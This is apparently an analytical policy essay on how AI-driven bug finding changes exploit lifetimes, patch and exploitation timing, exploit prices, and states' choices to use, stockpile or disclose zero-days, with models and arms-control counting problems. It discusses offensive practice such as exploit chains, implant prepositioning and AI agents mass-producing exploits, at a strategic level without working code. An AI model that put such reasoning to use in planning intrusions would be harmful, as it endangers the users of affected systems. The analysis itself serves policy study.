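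None of this matters much to someone who holds a secret exploit. Cutting Chrome's time to fix from 44 days to 21 would take about three weeks off an exploit's life, less than 1% of BUSBY's mean of 6.9 years. Even if makers fixed every bug the day it was reported, the exploit's life would shrink by only about 4%, by the Zero Day Initiative's figures. How long a secret exploit lasts depends mostly on how long somebody else takes to find the bug, and these records begin only after that.

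How long users take to install patches matters more to attackers who rely on n-days, and that time has grown. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that the median organisation took 11 days longer to patch than a year earlier. Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In* (2026) puts the new median at 43 days and reports that organisations fully dealt with 26% of the vulnerabilities in the KEV catalogue, down from 38%. They also had 45% more critical vulnerabilities to handle. These figures mostly describe 2025, before the largest wave of AI finds, so they may have worsened since.

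### Why the times to attack disagree

Published figures for how soon attackers exploit a vulnerability range from 80 days after disclosure to a week before the patch. Besides those from Lbath and colleagues and from Garrity, the best-known figures come from Mandiant, Google's incident response company, and the security company Rapid7. Mandiant's series appears in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, and Rapid7's figures appear in its *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*.

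| Source | What it measures | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lbath and colleagues | CVE record to listing in the KEV catalogue, for entries listed within 90 days | Median | 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026 |
| Garrity | CVE record to first evidence of exploitation, for bugs of any age | Median | 120 days in 2025, 80 days in early 2026 |
| Help Net Security, on Mandiant's data | Patch to first observed attack | Mean | 63 days in 2018, −1 in 2024, about −7 in 2025 |
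| Rapid7 | Time to listing in the KEV catalogue | Median | From 8.5 to 5 days |
| Rapid7 | The same | Mean | From 61 to 28.5 days |

Rapid7's two rows show how much the choice of statistic matters. In the same data, the mean is about six or seven times the median because a few vulnerabilities that attackers began using very late raise the mean.

In Mandiant's series, zero-days lower the mean time from patch to exploitation. If attackers exploit nine vulnerabilities five days after the patch and one zero-day 115 days before it, the mean is −7 days, although the median is still five days after the patch. Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) takes the −7 to mean that exploitation routinely begins before a patch is out, but a handful of long-running zero-days could produce the same number. If attackers had used the zero-day in secret for 215 days instead of 115, the mean would have been −17. A falling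 mean can therefore result from some exploits lasting longer, which is slower turnover.

Mandiant's estimate also can't show what AI did in 2026, because it covers 2025. Most of the fall happened even earlier. Lbath and colleagues point out that the mean had already reached five days in 2023, before language models were finding vulnerabilities in real software.

VulnCheck's drop from 120 to 80 days extends into 2026, but it does not clearly show a speed-up, because the median depends on the mix of old and new bugs in the list. A flaw from 2019 that attackers first exploited in 2026 counts as a delay of seven years. VulnCheck added 495 vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, and attackers exploited about 200 of them within 31 days of disclosure, almost the same number as in 2024 and 2025. The median is the 248th entry, only about 50 entries after those early cases, so a few dozen more or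 fewer old bugs would move it by weeks. The share exploited on or before the day of disclosure fell from 28.9% to 23.4%.

Lbath and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving out entries that CISA listed more than 90 days after the record. This makes recent years comparable with earlier ones, but hides any change among slower cases. Between 24% and 30% of each year's entries were in the catalogue by the day of the record, with no trend. The median delay before public exploit code appeared was five days in 2026, compared with one or two days from 2020 to 2025.

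The lists differ a great deal. VulnCheck set up real vulnerable machines as bait and saw attackers exploit 61 of the 495 vulnerabilities on its list. CISA had added only 12 of those 61 to the KEV catalogue. A third of VulnCheck's entries concern systems for managing websites, mostly WordPress plugins. Google's list is far shorter, with 141 vulnerabilities in eight months, which is why Google finds that attackers exploited 0.23% of new disclosures, while VulnCheck's ratio is 1.4%.

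The Zero Day Clock, a tracker cited by the security training organisation SANS, gives a much more alarming figure, with the mean time from disclosure to confirmed exploitation falling below one day in 2026. This mean could be as sensitive to a few extreme cases as Mandiant's. The most comparable series, from Lbath and colleagues, shows no speed-up in records published up to mid-July.

### Two readings of the flat series

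Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for why the times to fix and to attack haven't changed. Defenders may have handled more findings, and more serious ones, without slowing down. Or attackers may not yet be using AI at scale, or may be using it in ways that don't appear in the catalogues. The records don't yet show which explanation is right, and both may be partly true.

Under the first explanation, arsenals could be depleting faster even though the median time to fix is flat. If makers fix twice as many bugs a year and each fix takes as long as before, they may also remove more bugs from arsenals. But the median covers only bugs that makers have fixed, so it leaves out most of the reports that AI users send in bulk to outside maintainers, which are still open.

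Some evidence suggests that attackers have been late to use AI. In May 2026, Google reported the first confirmed zero-day exploit built with AI. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) says it bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular tool for managing servers. The criminals planned to use it on a large scale, but mistakes in their code probably got in the way, and Google told the tool's developers, who released a patch. The exploit therefore entered and left an arsenal before doing much damage. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) dates from November, four months after the last records in the KEV series.

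Attacks can also go undetected for a long time. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days between break-in and discovery across all its 2025 cases, but 122 days for espionage. Intruders who used BRICKSTORM, a hidden backdoor often placed on network devices, went undetected for 393 days on average. If a spy agency had used a new AI-built exploit in June 2026 and stayed hidden that long, investigators would not discover it until the summer of 2027. The flat series is therefore reasonable evidence that AI had not made criminals much faster by mid-2026, but it is almost no evidence about intelligence agencies.

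AI may also increase the number of exploited n-days more than the speed of exploitation. Half of the attacks in the KEV series already come within five days, so attackers can't get much faster. AI would help them more with vulnerabilities that nobody used to think worth the effort. Google's figures show a rise in exploited n-days to about two and a half times the 2025 rate, while VulnCheck's count of early exploitation stayed flat. Google's figures include July and August, when disclosures were highest, while VulnCheck's stop in June. That could explain part of the difference, but so could the different lists they use.

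### Have exploit prices changed?

Exploit prices could be evidence of faster turnover that does not appear in the public records, because buyers should pay less for an exploit they expect to lose sooner. If access through an exploit is worth $1 million a year to an agency, an exploit with a mean life of 6.9 years is worth up to $6.9 million. If the hazard rate triples, the mean life falls to 2.3 years and the maximum value falls to $2.3 million.

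Supply also affects the price. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) describes the value of a vulnerability as the expected payoff from lasting access, minus costs that include decay over time, and argues that AI is speeding things up on both sides. If AI makes exploits easier to produce, prices fall even if each exploit lasts as long as before, but if it makes good exploits scarce, prices can rise even though those exploits stop working sooner. Something like this happened before AI. According to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, faster updates from Apple and Google shortened the life of phone exploits, while the broker Zerodium's top payout of about $2.5 million lost its appeal because newer rivals paid far more.

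There is no good evidence of a price change in 2026. ForkLog reports that Crowdfense currently offers up to $7 million for an iPhone exploit and $5 million for an Android one, the same figures that *What Is a Bug Worth?* gives from the broker's 2024 list. The market may be stable, or Crowdfense may just not have updated its list. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) treats a broker's public list as an offer and a forum advert as an asking price, and accepts neither as proof of a sale.

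Criminal forums show an active market but no trend. Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026) includes a WordPress exploit at $105,000 and one for Microsoft's Exchange mail server at $200,000, both from May. *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (Antipov, 2026) describes a study of such adverts from January to October by the Russian security company BI.ZONE. Some deals closed in under six hours. Sellers most often offered exploits for Microsoft products (32%) and WordPress (15%), and they claimed in only a quarter of the adverts that the exploit worked on current versions. Nobody has independently confirmed that these exploits work as advertised.

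The oddest figure is the value put on the WordPress exploit chain that Searchlight Cyber's researcher built with $25 of AI. Pixee's *A $500K Exploit, Found for $25. Then Weaponized in 72 Hours* (2026) values the chain at $500,000, almost five times what the forum seller had asked two months earlier for what sounds like a similar product. If skilled people can keep making such exploits for about $25, the price should fall sharply. But attackers were using this one three days after the patch came out on 17 July, so a buyer who had paid $500,000 for exclusive access in early July would have had it for only a couple of weeks.

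In *Introducing the Half-Day*, Claudia d'Antoine (2026) of the New York security firm Margin Research uses "half-day" for a zero-day in software that the leading AI models examine so heavily that buyers must already assume it will have a short life. She expects the supply of half-days to swing quickly between too many and too few. She also writes that zero-days now become n-days much sooner. People in her trade would notice this long before it appeared in public records, so her account deserves some weight, but she gives no lifetimes or prices to support it. Her argument also applies only to the popular software on which AI companies train and test their models, so an exploit for an obscure plant controller would still last as long as an ordinary zero-day.

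## Does faster decay change whether holders use, keep or disclose their exploits?

The holder of an exploit can use it now, save it for later or report the flaw to the software's maker. If exploits have shorter lives, as d'Antoine says her half-days do, holders should be less inclined to save them. How much less depends mainly on what they are waiting for and how easily they could replace an exploit.

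### Use it now or wait

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models the choice between using an exploit and saving it. Each year, the holder learns the current stakes, which may be high in a war and low in a quiet year, and then chooses. It knows how likely high stakes are in future years, but not when they will come. If it uses the exploit, it gains an amount equal to the current stakes, but the victim may notice. If it waits, somebody else may find the flaw first.

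The model has four quantities:

- Persistence, *P*, is the chance that an exploit still works next year if the holder doesn't use it this year.
- Stealth, *S* (not the size of a stock here), is the chance that it still works next year if the holder does use it.
- The discount factor, *w*, is what a gain of 1 next year is worth today.
- *V* is the value of holding a working exploit at the start of a year, before the stakes are known.

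If the stakes this year are *s*, using the exploit is worth *s* + *wSV*, which is the gain now plus the discounted value of an exploit that may survive. Waiting is worth *wPV*. The holder should therefore use the exploit when

*s* > *wV*(*P* − *S*).

The stakes have to exceed the right-hand side. *P* − *S* is the extra risk of losing the exploit by using it, and *wV* is what the holder would lose.

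BUSBY's loss rate of 0.145 a year gives a persistence of 0.87. If AI tripled that rate, persistence would fall to 0.65. With *w* = 0.9, *V* = 10 and *S* = 0.4, the threshold would drop from 4.2 to 2.3, so a target worth 3 would become worth the risk.

*V* would fall too, because an exploit that dies sooner is worth less. Let *q* be the chance that a year's stakes reach the threshold, and *G* the average gain when they do. Then *V* = *q*(*G* + *wSV*) + (1 − *q*)*wPV*, which Axelrod and Iliev rearrange to give

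*V* = *qG* / (1 − *wP* + *qw*(*P* − *S*)).

The best threshold is the one that makes *V* largest. They illustrate it with a die, so that the stakes each year are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6. For international politics, where a few events matter far more than the rest, they change the six values to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Keeping *w* at 0.9 and *S* at 0.4, the formula gives these results:

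| Possible stakes | Persistence | *V* | Threshold | Holder uses the exploit at stakes of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 0.87 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 3 or more |
| 1 to 6 | 0.65 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 2 or more |
| 1 to 32 | 0.87 | 22.3 | 9.5 | 16 or more |
| 1 to 32 | 0.65 | 17.7 | 4.0 | 4 or more |

Faster decay raises how often the holder uses its exploit from four years out of six to five with ordinary stakes, and from two to four with the uneven stakes. The effect is therefore larger for a holder that was saving its exploit for a rare crisis.

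These figures probably overstate the effect, because they keep stealth fixed. A software maker that finds a flaw with AI ends the life of an exploit whether or not it has been used. If *S* fell in the same proportion as *P*, from 0.4 to 0.3, the threshold in the first example would be about 3.2 instead of 2.3. If AI also helped victims notice intruders, so that *S* fell to 0.1, the threshold would be about 5, higher than it was at the start. Better detection makes holders more patient, so it can offset the impatience that better bug hunting causes.

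Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to four cases. One is Stuxnet, the worm that disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. It relied on four zero-days, so its persistence was probably low. It also stayed hidden for 17 months, and the attackers had a lot at stake. All three factors favoured early use. Another case is economic. In 2010 China cut off exports of rare earths to Japan in a dispute over a detained trawler captain, and other countries responded by investing in their own supplies. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have saved the export cutoff for a bigger dispute.

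The cases illustrate the model but hardly test it. Outsiders don't know how the attackers estimated persistence, stealth or the stakes, so they can explain almost any early attack by saying that persistence must have been low. Axelrod and Iliev, for example, suggest low persistence as one possible reason for China's everyday espionage. The model's rule is good advice for a holder, but there is little evidence that governments follow it.

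Some holders gain nothing by waiting. A thief who steals credit card numbers can gain roughly the same amount every year, but a gain next year is worth less than one now and may never come. Such criminals should use an exploit as soon as they have it, so faster decay would hardly change their timing. The criminals who built a zero-day with AI in 2026 behaved this way, since they planned to use it on a mass scale. Google testified in June that this was still the only zero-day it had confirmed an attacker had developed with AI (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

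### Using zero-days before AI finds them

In April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos, a forum post called *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days* argued that if holders expect Anthropic's partners to find and patch their zero-days, they should get as much use out of them as they can in the short time left. That would make the months after the announcement unusually dangerous. The author says they have no substantial background in cybersecurity and lists several reasons the argument could be wrong.

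Mythos may not find the same flaws as the people who built the best exploits, in which case persistence and the threshold barely fall. A holder that has kept only flaws that models miss is in this position, at least until a better model comes out. The author also suggests that the most valuable uses may be worth so much more than ordinary ones that waiting still makes sense. The table partly supports this, because with uneven stakes the holder still passes up the two smallest at the lower persistence.

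The author also wonders whether holders anticipated this and began using their stockpiled exploits earlier. Investigators caught more zero-days in use in 2026, as would be expected if they had, but the rise has other possible causes.

The objection that matters most is that holders who expect to get powerful bug-finding tools of their own may value their present stock less and so feel less urgency to use it. Axelrod and Iliev's model leaves out replacement, but the following extension, which is not theirs, adds it. Suppose a holder that loses an exploit gets an equivalent one by the next year with probability *r*. Its chance of having a working exploit next year is then *P* + *r*(1 − *P*) if it waits and *S* + *r*(1 − *S*) if it doesn't. The difference between the two is (*P* − *S*)(1 − *r*), so for a fixed *V* the threshold becomes

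*wV*(*P* − *S*)(1 − *r*).

If *r* is 0.8, the thresholds of 4.2 and 2.3 shrink to about 0.85 and 0.45. Faster decay now lowers the threshold by only 0.4 instead of 2, so holders do have less urgency to use exploits before they expire, as claimed. But they are also much readier to use them than before, because they lose little when an exploit is easy to replace.

*V* would not stay fixed, however, because a holder that can replace its losses has a working exploit more often. This raises *V* and offsets part of the effect. With the ordinary die and a persistence of 0.87, a 50% chance of replacement lowers the threshold only from 2.5 to 2.1. At 90% the threshold falls just below 1, and the holder uses the exploit every year. So replacement has to be quite dependable before it changes behaviour much.

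Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI who now advises Anthropic, says in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* that a state with a model like Mythos would probably use it for espionage and prepositioning rather than a rush of attacks. Prepositioning means gaining access to networks now in case it is useful later. He expects such a state to avoid drawing attention, so that nobody looks for the flaws it has found. Smeets likewise suggested in 2018 that decay might explain why states deploy cyberweapons less than espionage tools.

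Buchanan's reasoning is about newly found flaws, but it also applies to the old stocks discussed in the forum post. Quiet spying has high stealth. With *S* at 0.8 and *P* at 0.87, the threshold in the first example is only 0.6, so an agency should already be using such an exploit on almost any target worth spying on. Prepositioning is even more attractive when exploits decay quickly, because an implant survives the patch for the hole it came through. A holder that fears losing an exploit can use it to put implants in as many networks as it dares and keep access after the exploit stops working.

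An intelligence agency with an implant already in place keeps its access after the flaw it used is patched. The Cipher Brief's *Anthropic Mythos We've Opened Pandora's Box* therefore goes too far when it predicts that agencies will lose their sources as companies patch the flaws the agencies rely on. They will lose some, especially on phones, where they may have to break in again after each restart.

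Using an exploit also has downsides besides losing it. Stuxnet escaped from Natanz, which revealed the operation and broke a precedent against industrial sabotage, and Axelrod and Iliev suspect that its makers did not give this enough weight. A government with no pressing target may let an exploit expire rather than risk retaliation. Terrorists don't have this worry, and Buchanan thinks they have every incentive to cause disruption, though they are also less likely to have a stock of zero-days.

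If faster decay leads states to use their exploits sooner, most of the extra use is likely to be quiet intrusion that investigators may not discover for a year or more.

### Keep the flaw or report it

A government can also give up an exploit by telling the software's maker about the flaw, which protects its own citizens once they install the patch. The United States decides whether to do this through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. "Equities" are the competing interests that different parts of the government have in a flaw. Buchanan traces the process to a study that followed Edward Snowden's disclosures.

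The rules were secret until November 2017, when Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, released them. The 14-page charter covers whether, how and when the government tells companies about zero-days (Security Today, *Trump Administration Releases VEP Charter to Increase Transparency*, 2017). The National Security Council oversees the decisions (Defense Daily, *White House Releases Charter Detailing Software Vulnerability Disclosure Process*). The policy's main aim is to "prioritize the public's interest in cybersecurity" by disclosing flaws (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *To Disclose or Not To Disclose*, 2017). It still lets agencies keep some flaws for operations.

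More frequent collisions can tip this choice toward disclosure. Let *b* be a secret flaw's yearly value to the government, *a* the yearly chance that a hostile party finds it and uses it against the public, and *H* the harm that would follow. Keeping the flaw makes sense as long as *b* is greater than *aH*. Suppose the flaw is worth $1 million a year and an attack would do $20 million in harm. With a 3% chance of attack, the expected harm is $600,000 a year, so the government should keep the flaw. If AI triples the chance to 9%, the expected harm rises to $1.8 million a year and the government should report it.

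The chance that defenders find the flaw does not appear in the comparison, because a fix ends both the benefit and the danger. A higher collision rate is therefore a reason to disclose only to the extent that attackers are the ones finding the flaws. Public studies of collisions mostly count researchers who report what they find, so they can't be used to estimate *a*.

In *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*, Herr and Schneier (2017) argued that the collision rate, or how often different parties find the same flaw, should be a key element in the government's decision whether to disclose a flaw. They also estimated that rediscovery of flaws the US government kept secret might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. They reached that estimate by applying their rates to the NSA's stock, a step they soon withdrew. Their main argument doesn't depend on the estimate, and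 AI strengthens that argument, at least for flaws that common models can find.

An agency that finds a flaw with a widely available model should assume that rivals can find it too, so *a* is high. A flaw that its experts found by hand, and that models keep missing, is safer to keep. An agency that disclosed the first kind and kept the second would report many more flaws than before without giving up its best exploits. The public would gain less than the number of reports suggests, since the software's maker might soon have found many of the same flaws with the same model.

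AI also finds too many vulnerabilities for officials to debate each one at length. The US government disclosed 39 zero-days in 2023, while outside firms confirmed more than a thousand serious vulnerabilities from a single scan by Anthropic. Daniel (2026), writing with Jason Healey in *After the Flood*, argues that the United States must change how it decides which vulnerabilities to retain because AI will find many more of them. Melissa Hathaway, whose article Schneier (2026) summarises in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, sees growing tension between offensive and defensive interests and wants governments to coordinate patching on a large scale.

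Reporting a flaw helps only if the vendor fixes it. Michael Sulmeyer, a former US assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, says in the ChinaTalk interview that the government's process works well only when vendors treat the fix as urgent. If the vendor delays, the agency may stop using its exploit while others can still find the flaw. Agencies that expect delays will be more inclined to keep their exploits.

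Buchanan calls Project Glasswing one of the first attempts by a private company to run its own, almost multinational, equities process. Anthropic has to make some of the same decisions as the government, including who gets access to its model, which makers hear about a flaw first and when the public learns the details. But Anthropic says it has no wish to use the flaws for attack, so it doesn't face the hardest part of the government's decision, which is whether to give up a flaw it wants to use.

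Anthropic promised to report after 90 days on what had been fixed, which Sulmeyer thought would be a good test of the partners' urgency. The results in open-source software have been poor. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, reports that by Anthropic's count, 2,300 vulnerabilities had been disclosed in 392 projects by about the start of September, and 421 of the vulnerabilities (18%) were known to be patched. By November the share had fallen to 12%.

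The US government has also begun to collect AI-found flaws from others. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, describes a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which the White House created under an executive order and the Treasury helps to manage. Within days, Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) reported that the government had narrowed its plans. A company that sends an unpatched flaw to such a body has to trust that the government's own hackers won't get it first, which foreign companies may find especially hard to believe.

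### Who gains from faster decay?

Smeets argues that the short life of cyberweapons benefits great powers, which can afford to keep replacing them. *The Invisible Costs of Cyber Weapons*, a reply to him published by the think tank CIRSD, helps to explain why replacement is expensive. Almost all the cost of a cyberweapon is in research and development, and a state whose exploit stops working has to pay for much of that again. An army can replace a lost tank without redesigning it, because most of a tank's cost is in production.

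The yearly cost of maintaining a stock of exploits is its size times the hazard rate times the cost of each new exploit. Suppose a state wants to keep 50 exploits and each costs $1 million. At BUSBY's rate of loss, it spends about $7 million a year. If the hazard triples, it must spend $22 million a year, and a state that can't raise its budget ends up with only 17 exploits. This is the effect Smeets has in mind. But if AI also cuts the cost of an exploit to $100,000, maintaining all 50 costs about $2 million a year, less than before AI. Faster decay favours rich states only if the cost of replacement falls by a smaller factor than the hazard rises.

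For some exploits, the cost has fallen much further than that. Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox with an open-weight model cost about $1,000 each, not counting preparation. In April, Joyce guessed in *Mythos, Glasswing and the Vuln-pocalypse* (2026) that adversaries would have abilities like those of Mythos in six to 18 months. An open-weight model came close after about four months.

Joyce, who once led the NSA's main hacking unit, also expected Glasswing to harden only a handful of platforms, such as those from Apple, Microsoft and Google. He thought the industrial controllers, municipal systems and old business software that everyone else depends on would get no such review. If he is right, poorer attackers will gain most against these systems, because exploits for them are cheap to make with AI and keep working when owners don't install patches, which they rarely do.

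Great powers keep more of their advantage against phones and other well-defended targets. Replacing an exploit chain for a new phone still takes skilled people as well as a good model, and the largest states can pay for both. They may also get the best models first. In June 2026, *Policy Pulse* described the US government as a gatekeeper for the most capable American models. A small state that can suddenly make 50 exploits a year still needs people to choose targets, run operations and make sense of what they steal. Smeets's book *No Shortcuts*, which he discusses in Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, is about why states struggle to build a military cyber force at all.

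Smeets's claim therefore still seems right for the hardest targets but no longer holds for the rest. Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, expects AI bug finding to favour defenders in the long run, after a difficult 2026 and 2027 in which patches reach users too slowly. If so, poorer attackers' gains may be temporary where owners can update their systems, and will last longest in factories and other places where owners can't.

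The buyers with the most to lose may be police forces and smaller agencies that rely on commercial hacking tools to get into suspects' phones. Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, reports the cryptographer Matthew Green's argument that technology companies could use AI to find and patch flaws before anyone turns them into exploits. The tools that bypass encryption would then have fewer flaws to exploit, even though the encryption itself would be no stronger. A large intelligence agency could look for replacement exploits itself, but a police force would have to wait for its supplier to find one and then pay whatever it cost.

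## Does faster turnover make counts of cyber capabilities more or less meaningful?

The United States and the Soviet Union could limit their nuclear arsenals partly because each knew roughly what the other had. A government that wanted to limit exploits in the same way would first have to decide what to count. Faster turnover would also make any single count a poor guide to what a state will have next year. It could make a series of counts a better guide to how many exploits the state can produce, but only under conditions that real arsenals rarely meet.

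### One arsenal, four numbers

Suppose an agency breaks into phones through the web browser. It needs a chain of three exploits: one for the browser, one to escape the sandbox that isolates the browser from the rest of the phone, and one for the core of the operating system. It knows of three flaws in the browser, two in the sandbox and two in the core, and has written one version of each exploit for older phones and another for newer ones. It can combine these exploits in 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 ways on each kind of phone. Then the phone's maker fixes both core flaws with one update.

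| What the agency counts | Before the update | Once every phone has the update |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | 7 | 5 |
| Exploits | 14 | 10 |
| Chains | 24 | 0 |
| Phones within reach | 50 million | 0 |

The agency has lost less than a third of its arsenal if it counts exploits, but all of it if it counts chains. Even the count of 24 chains assumes that chains may share exploits, and it falls to four if each exploit may appear in only one chain.

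Real collections are just as hard to count. *Google uncovers Coruna iOS Exploit Kit targeting iOS 13–17.2.1* (Paganini, 2026) describes a kit of 23 exploits in five chains. A count of CVE records would come to fewer than 23 because several of the exploits have no CVE number. The kit also does not work against the latest version of iOS, so the number of fully updated iPhones it can compromise is zero.

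A few cyber capabilities can also reach many targets. The U.S. Department of Justice announced that a former general manager at an American defence contractor, who had admitted stealing eight exploit components over three years, was sentenced to 87 months. The prosecutor said the components would have let Russia into millions of devices. Prosecutors have reason to stress the harm, but a handful of exploits for popular products could plausibly reach that many.

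AI makes exploit counts very easy to inflate. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, the security researcher Sean Heelan describes giving agents built on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 a single zero-day vulnerability in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. The agents wrote more than 40 distinct exploits for it, covering six combinations of defences and goals. A run with Opus cost about $30. A state could add all of these exploits to its declared total, but one patch could disable them all because they rely on the same vulnerability.

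Counting vulnerabilities avoids this problem but includes many that are no use to an attacker. By that measure, Anthropic, which has reported thousands of flaws that remain unpatched, would have a far larger arsenal than the US government, whose stock Healey put in the dozens.

### What a declared total is worth a year later

If an arsenal is counted in working exploits, and these stop working at a constant hazard rate with a mean life of *L* years, the share of a declared stock that still works after *t* years is e^(−*t*/*L*). Keeping the stock at 100 takes 100/*L* new exploits a year.

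| Mean life | Share still working after a year | New exploits a year to keep 100 | Time to rebuild half after losing all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 years | 87% | 14.5 | 4.8 years |
| 2.3 years | 65% | 43.5 | 1.6 years |
| 1 year | 37% | 100 | 8 months |
| 3 months | 2% | 400 | 2 months |

The top row uses BUSBY's mean life, and the second row assumes that the hazard has tripled. The three-month life is only an illustration, though the exploits Epoch AI built for Firefox would last less than a week against up-to-date browsers.

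Two hypothetical states, Veld and Marn, each declare 100 exploits. Veld's target factory controllers and last 6.9 years on average, while Marn's target browsers and phones and last three months. A year later, 87 of Veld's original exploits still work, but only two of Marn's do. Marn has replaced the other 98, so its declared total is again 100.

The declarations also don't show how quickly each state could recover from losing its whole stock. If a state keeps producing at the old rate after such a loss, it has 100 × (1 − e^(−*t*/*L*)) exploits after *t* years. It gets back to 50 after about 0.69*L* years, the time given in the last column of the table. After one year Veld would have 13 or 14 exploits and Marn would have 98.

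An agreement to disclose every exploit to the software's makers would therefore be very unequal, even if each side gave up 100. Veld would be weakened for years and Marn for a few months. This calculation assumes that disclosure doesn't slow the production of new exploits. If makers used the disclosed exploits to find and fix whole families of similar flaws, both states would need longer to rebuild their arsenals.

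A missile that an inspector counts this year, by contrast, will normally still work next year. Vice made this comparison in 2017 about the NSA exploits that the Shadow Brokers published, which Microsoft had already patched after a reported warning from the NSA. For the same thing to happen to stolen missiles, the manufacturer would have to switch them off remotely.

### What a series of counts could reveal

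One advantage of short lives for an observer is that nearly every exploit in the stock is new. If both states have been producing exploits at a steady rate, 98% of Marn's working exploits are less than a year old, compared with 14% of Veld's. Veld's total mostly reflects older work by people who may have since left.

Faster turnover also makes counts reflect changes in production sooner. If both states doubled their output, Marn's stock would rise from 100 to 198 within a year, while Veld's would rise only to about 114. If both closed their research teams, Marn would have two exploits left after a year, while Veld would have 87 and look nearly as strong as before.

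An observer who knew the mean life could go further and estimate production. A state's new exploits in a year are roughly

(increase in the stock) + (average stock) / *L*.

Suppose a state declares 100 exploits one year and 120 the next. If exploits last 6.9 years on average, the state lost about 16 during the year, so it must have made about 36. The number made is more useful to a rival than the total of 120, because it indicates what the state could do in a long conflict.

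Fast turnover also makes one kind of cheating less useful. A state that promised to destroy its exploits could secretly keep copies, and nobody could prove that it had deleted them all. If exploits had a mean life of three months, about two of 100 hidden copies would still work after a year, compared with 87 if the mean life were 6.9 years. Secret production of new exploits would remain a problem in both cases.

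### Why the estimate usually fails

An observer can't estimate the other state's production from totals alone, because the estimate also depends on how long its exploits last. Estimates of mean life from before AI bug finding ranged from about one year to 6.9 years, and no newer ones are public. The rise from 100 to 120 would imply about 130 new exploits if the mean life were one year, but only about 36 if it were 6.9 years.

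A state could help by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each exploit and reporting a year later which ones still worked. If 65 out of 100 did, the mean life would be about 2.3 years. But the observer would have to trust the report. An inspector could check it only by watching the exploits run, and might then learn enough to find the flaws they use.

The holder may not know how many of its own exploits work either. Suppose each state tests its exploits once a year and removes those that no longer work. Just before the next test, 100 of the about 114 exploits on Veld's list would work, compared with 100 of the 500 on Marn's. Fast turnover keeps old exploits out of a stock only if the holder tests it often, which costs money and may expose the exploits.

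Counting gives every exploit the same weight, so the exploits also have to be comparable for the total to be meaningful. Smeets told Hear This Idea that a zero-day in the right Microsoft product could give access to computers all over the world, while another might affect only an obscure browser with few users in one country.

Estimating how many exploits a state makes from their average lifetime gives too low a number when lifetimes differ. Suppose half of a state's 100 exploits last 6.9 years on average and half last three months. To keep that stock, the state has to make about 7 of the long-lived kind and 200 of the short-lived kind each year. An observer who used the average of the two lifetimes, about 3.6 years, would estimate 28 new exploits a year instead of 207. To avoid this error, states would have to declare their exploits by category, but that would reveal which products they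 can attack.

### A state that stores nothing

In the extreme case, a state keeps no stockpile of exploits and builds each one when it needs it. If it builds one a week and discards it a week later, it produces 52 a year, but an inspector finds only one on any given day. If it waits until it has chosen a target and deletes the exploit after the operation, the inspector will usually find none.

Heelan expects AI to bring states closer to this. He argues that a state's ability to develop exploits will soon depend on how many tokens (the small units of text that language models read and write) it can process, rather than how many hackers it employs. His agents solved most of their tasks in under an hour. In the hardest task, GPT-5.2 had to write a file to disk despite several layers of protection. It succeeded in just over three hours, and all the attempts run in parallel cost about $150 in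 total.

QuickJS is much easier to attack than a real browser, as Heelan acknowledges, because its code is at least ten times smaller and simpler than the corresponding parts of Chrome and Firefox. Epoch AI's later success against Firefox suggests that he was right about the direction exploit development is taking, but its failure against Chrome suggests that a state can't yet rely on producing any exploit it wants on demand.

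Faster decay gives states a financial reason to make exploits on demand instead of stocking them. Keeping an exploit in stock costs about a seventh of its price each year if it lasts 6.9 years, and four times its price if it lasts three months. An agency that needs access to a certain kind of phone once a year should stock the long-lived exploit and make the short-lived one on demand. This is the biggest weakness in the case for counting, because a count reflects recent production best when exploits have short lives, but short lives also make a stock less worth keeping.

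Holders still have good reasons to store some exploits. A search for a new one can fail or take too long, so a government that expects a war will want some ready before it starts. Smeets compares cyber operations to stealing a handbag from a car. A thief who will take any bag can walk down a dark street with a hammer, but one who must take a particular bag from a moving car at two o'clock needs a great deal of preparation. States that need a specific effect at a specific time are more likely to keep exploits ready, and so to have a stock that can be counted.

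Heelan also distinguishes writing an exploit from working inside someone else's network. An agent can try thousands of versions of an exploit on a test machine and check each one automatically. Inside a real network, one mistake can alert the defenders and end the operation. A state with no stored exploits but an excellent exploit-writing model could therefore still lack the skill to do much once inside a network.

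States could also store vulnerabilities without writing exploits for them. A government with 100 vulnerabilities and a good AI model could truthfully declare that it had no exploits, and a week later it might have dozens.

### Measuring the state instead of its stock

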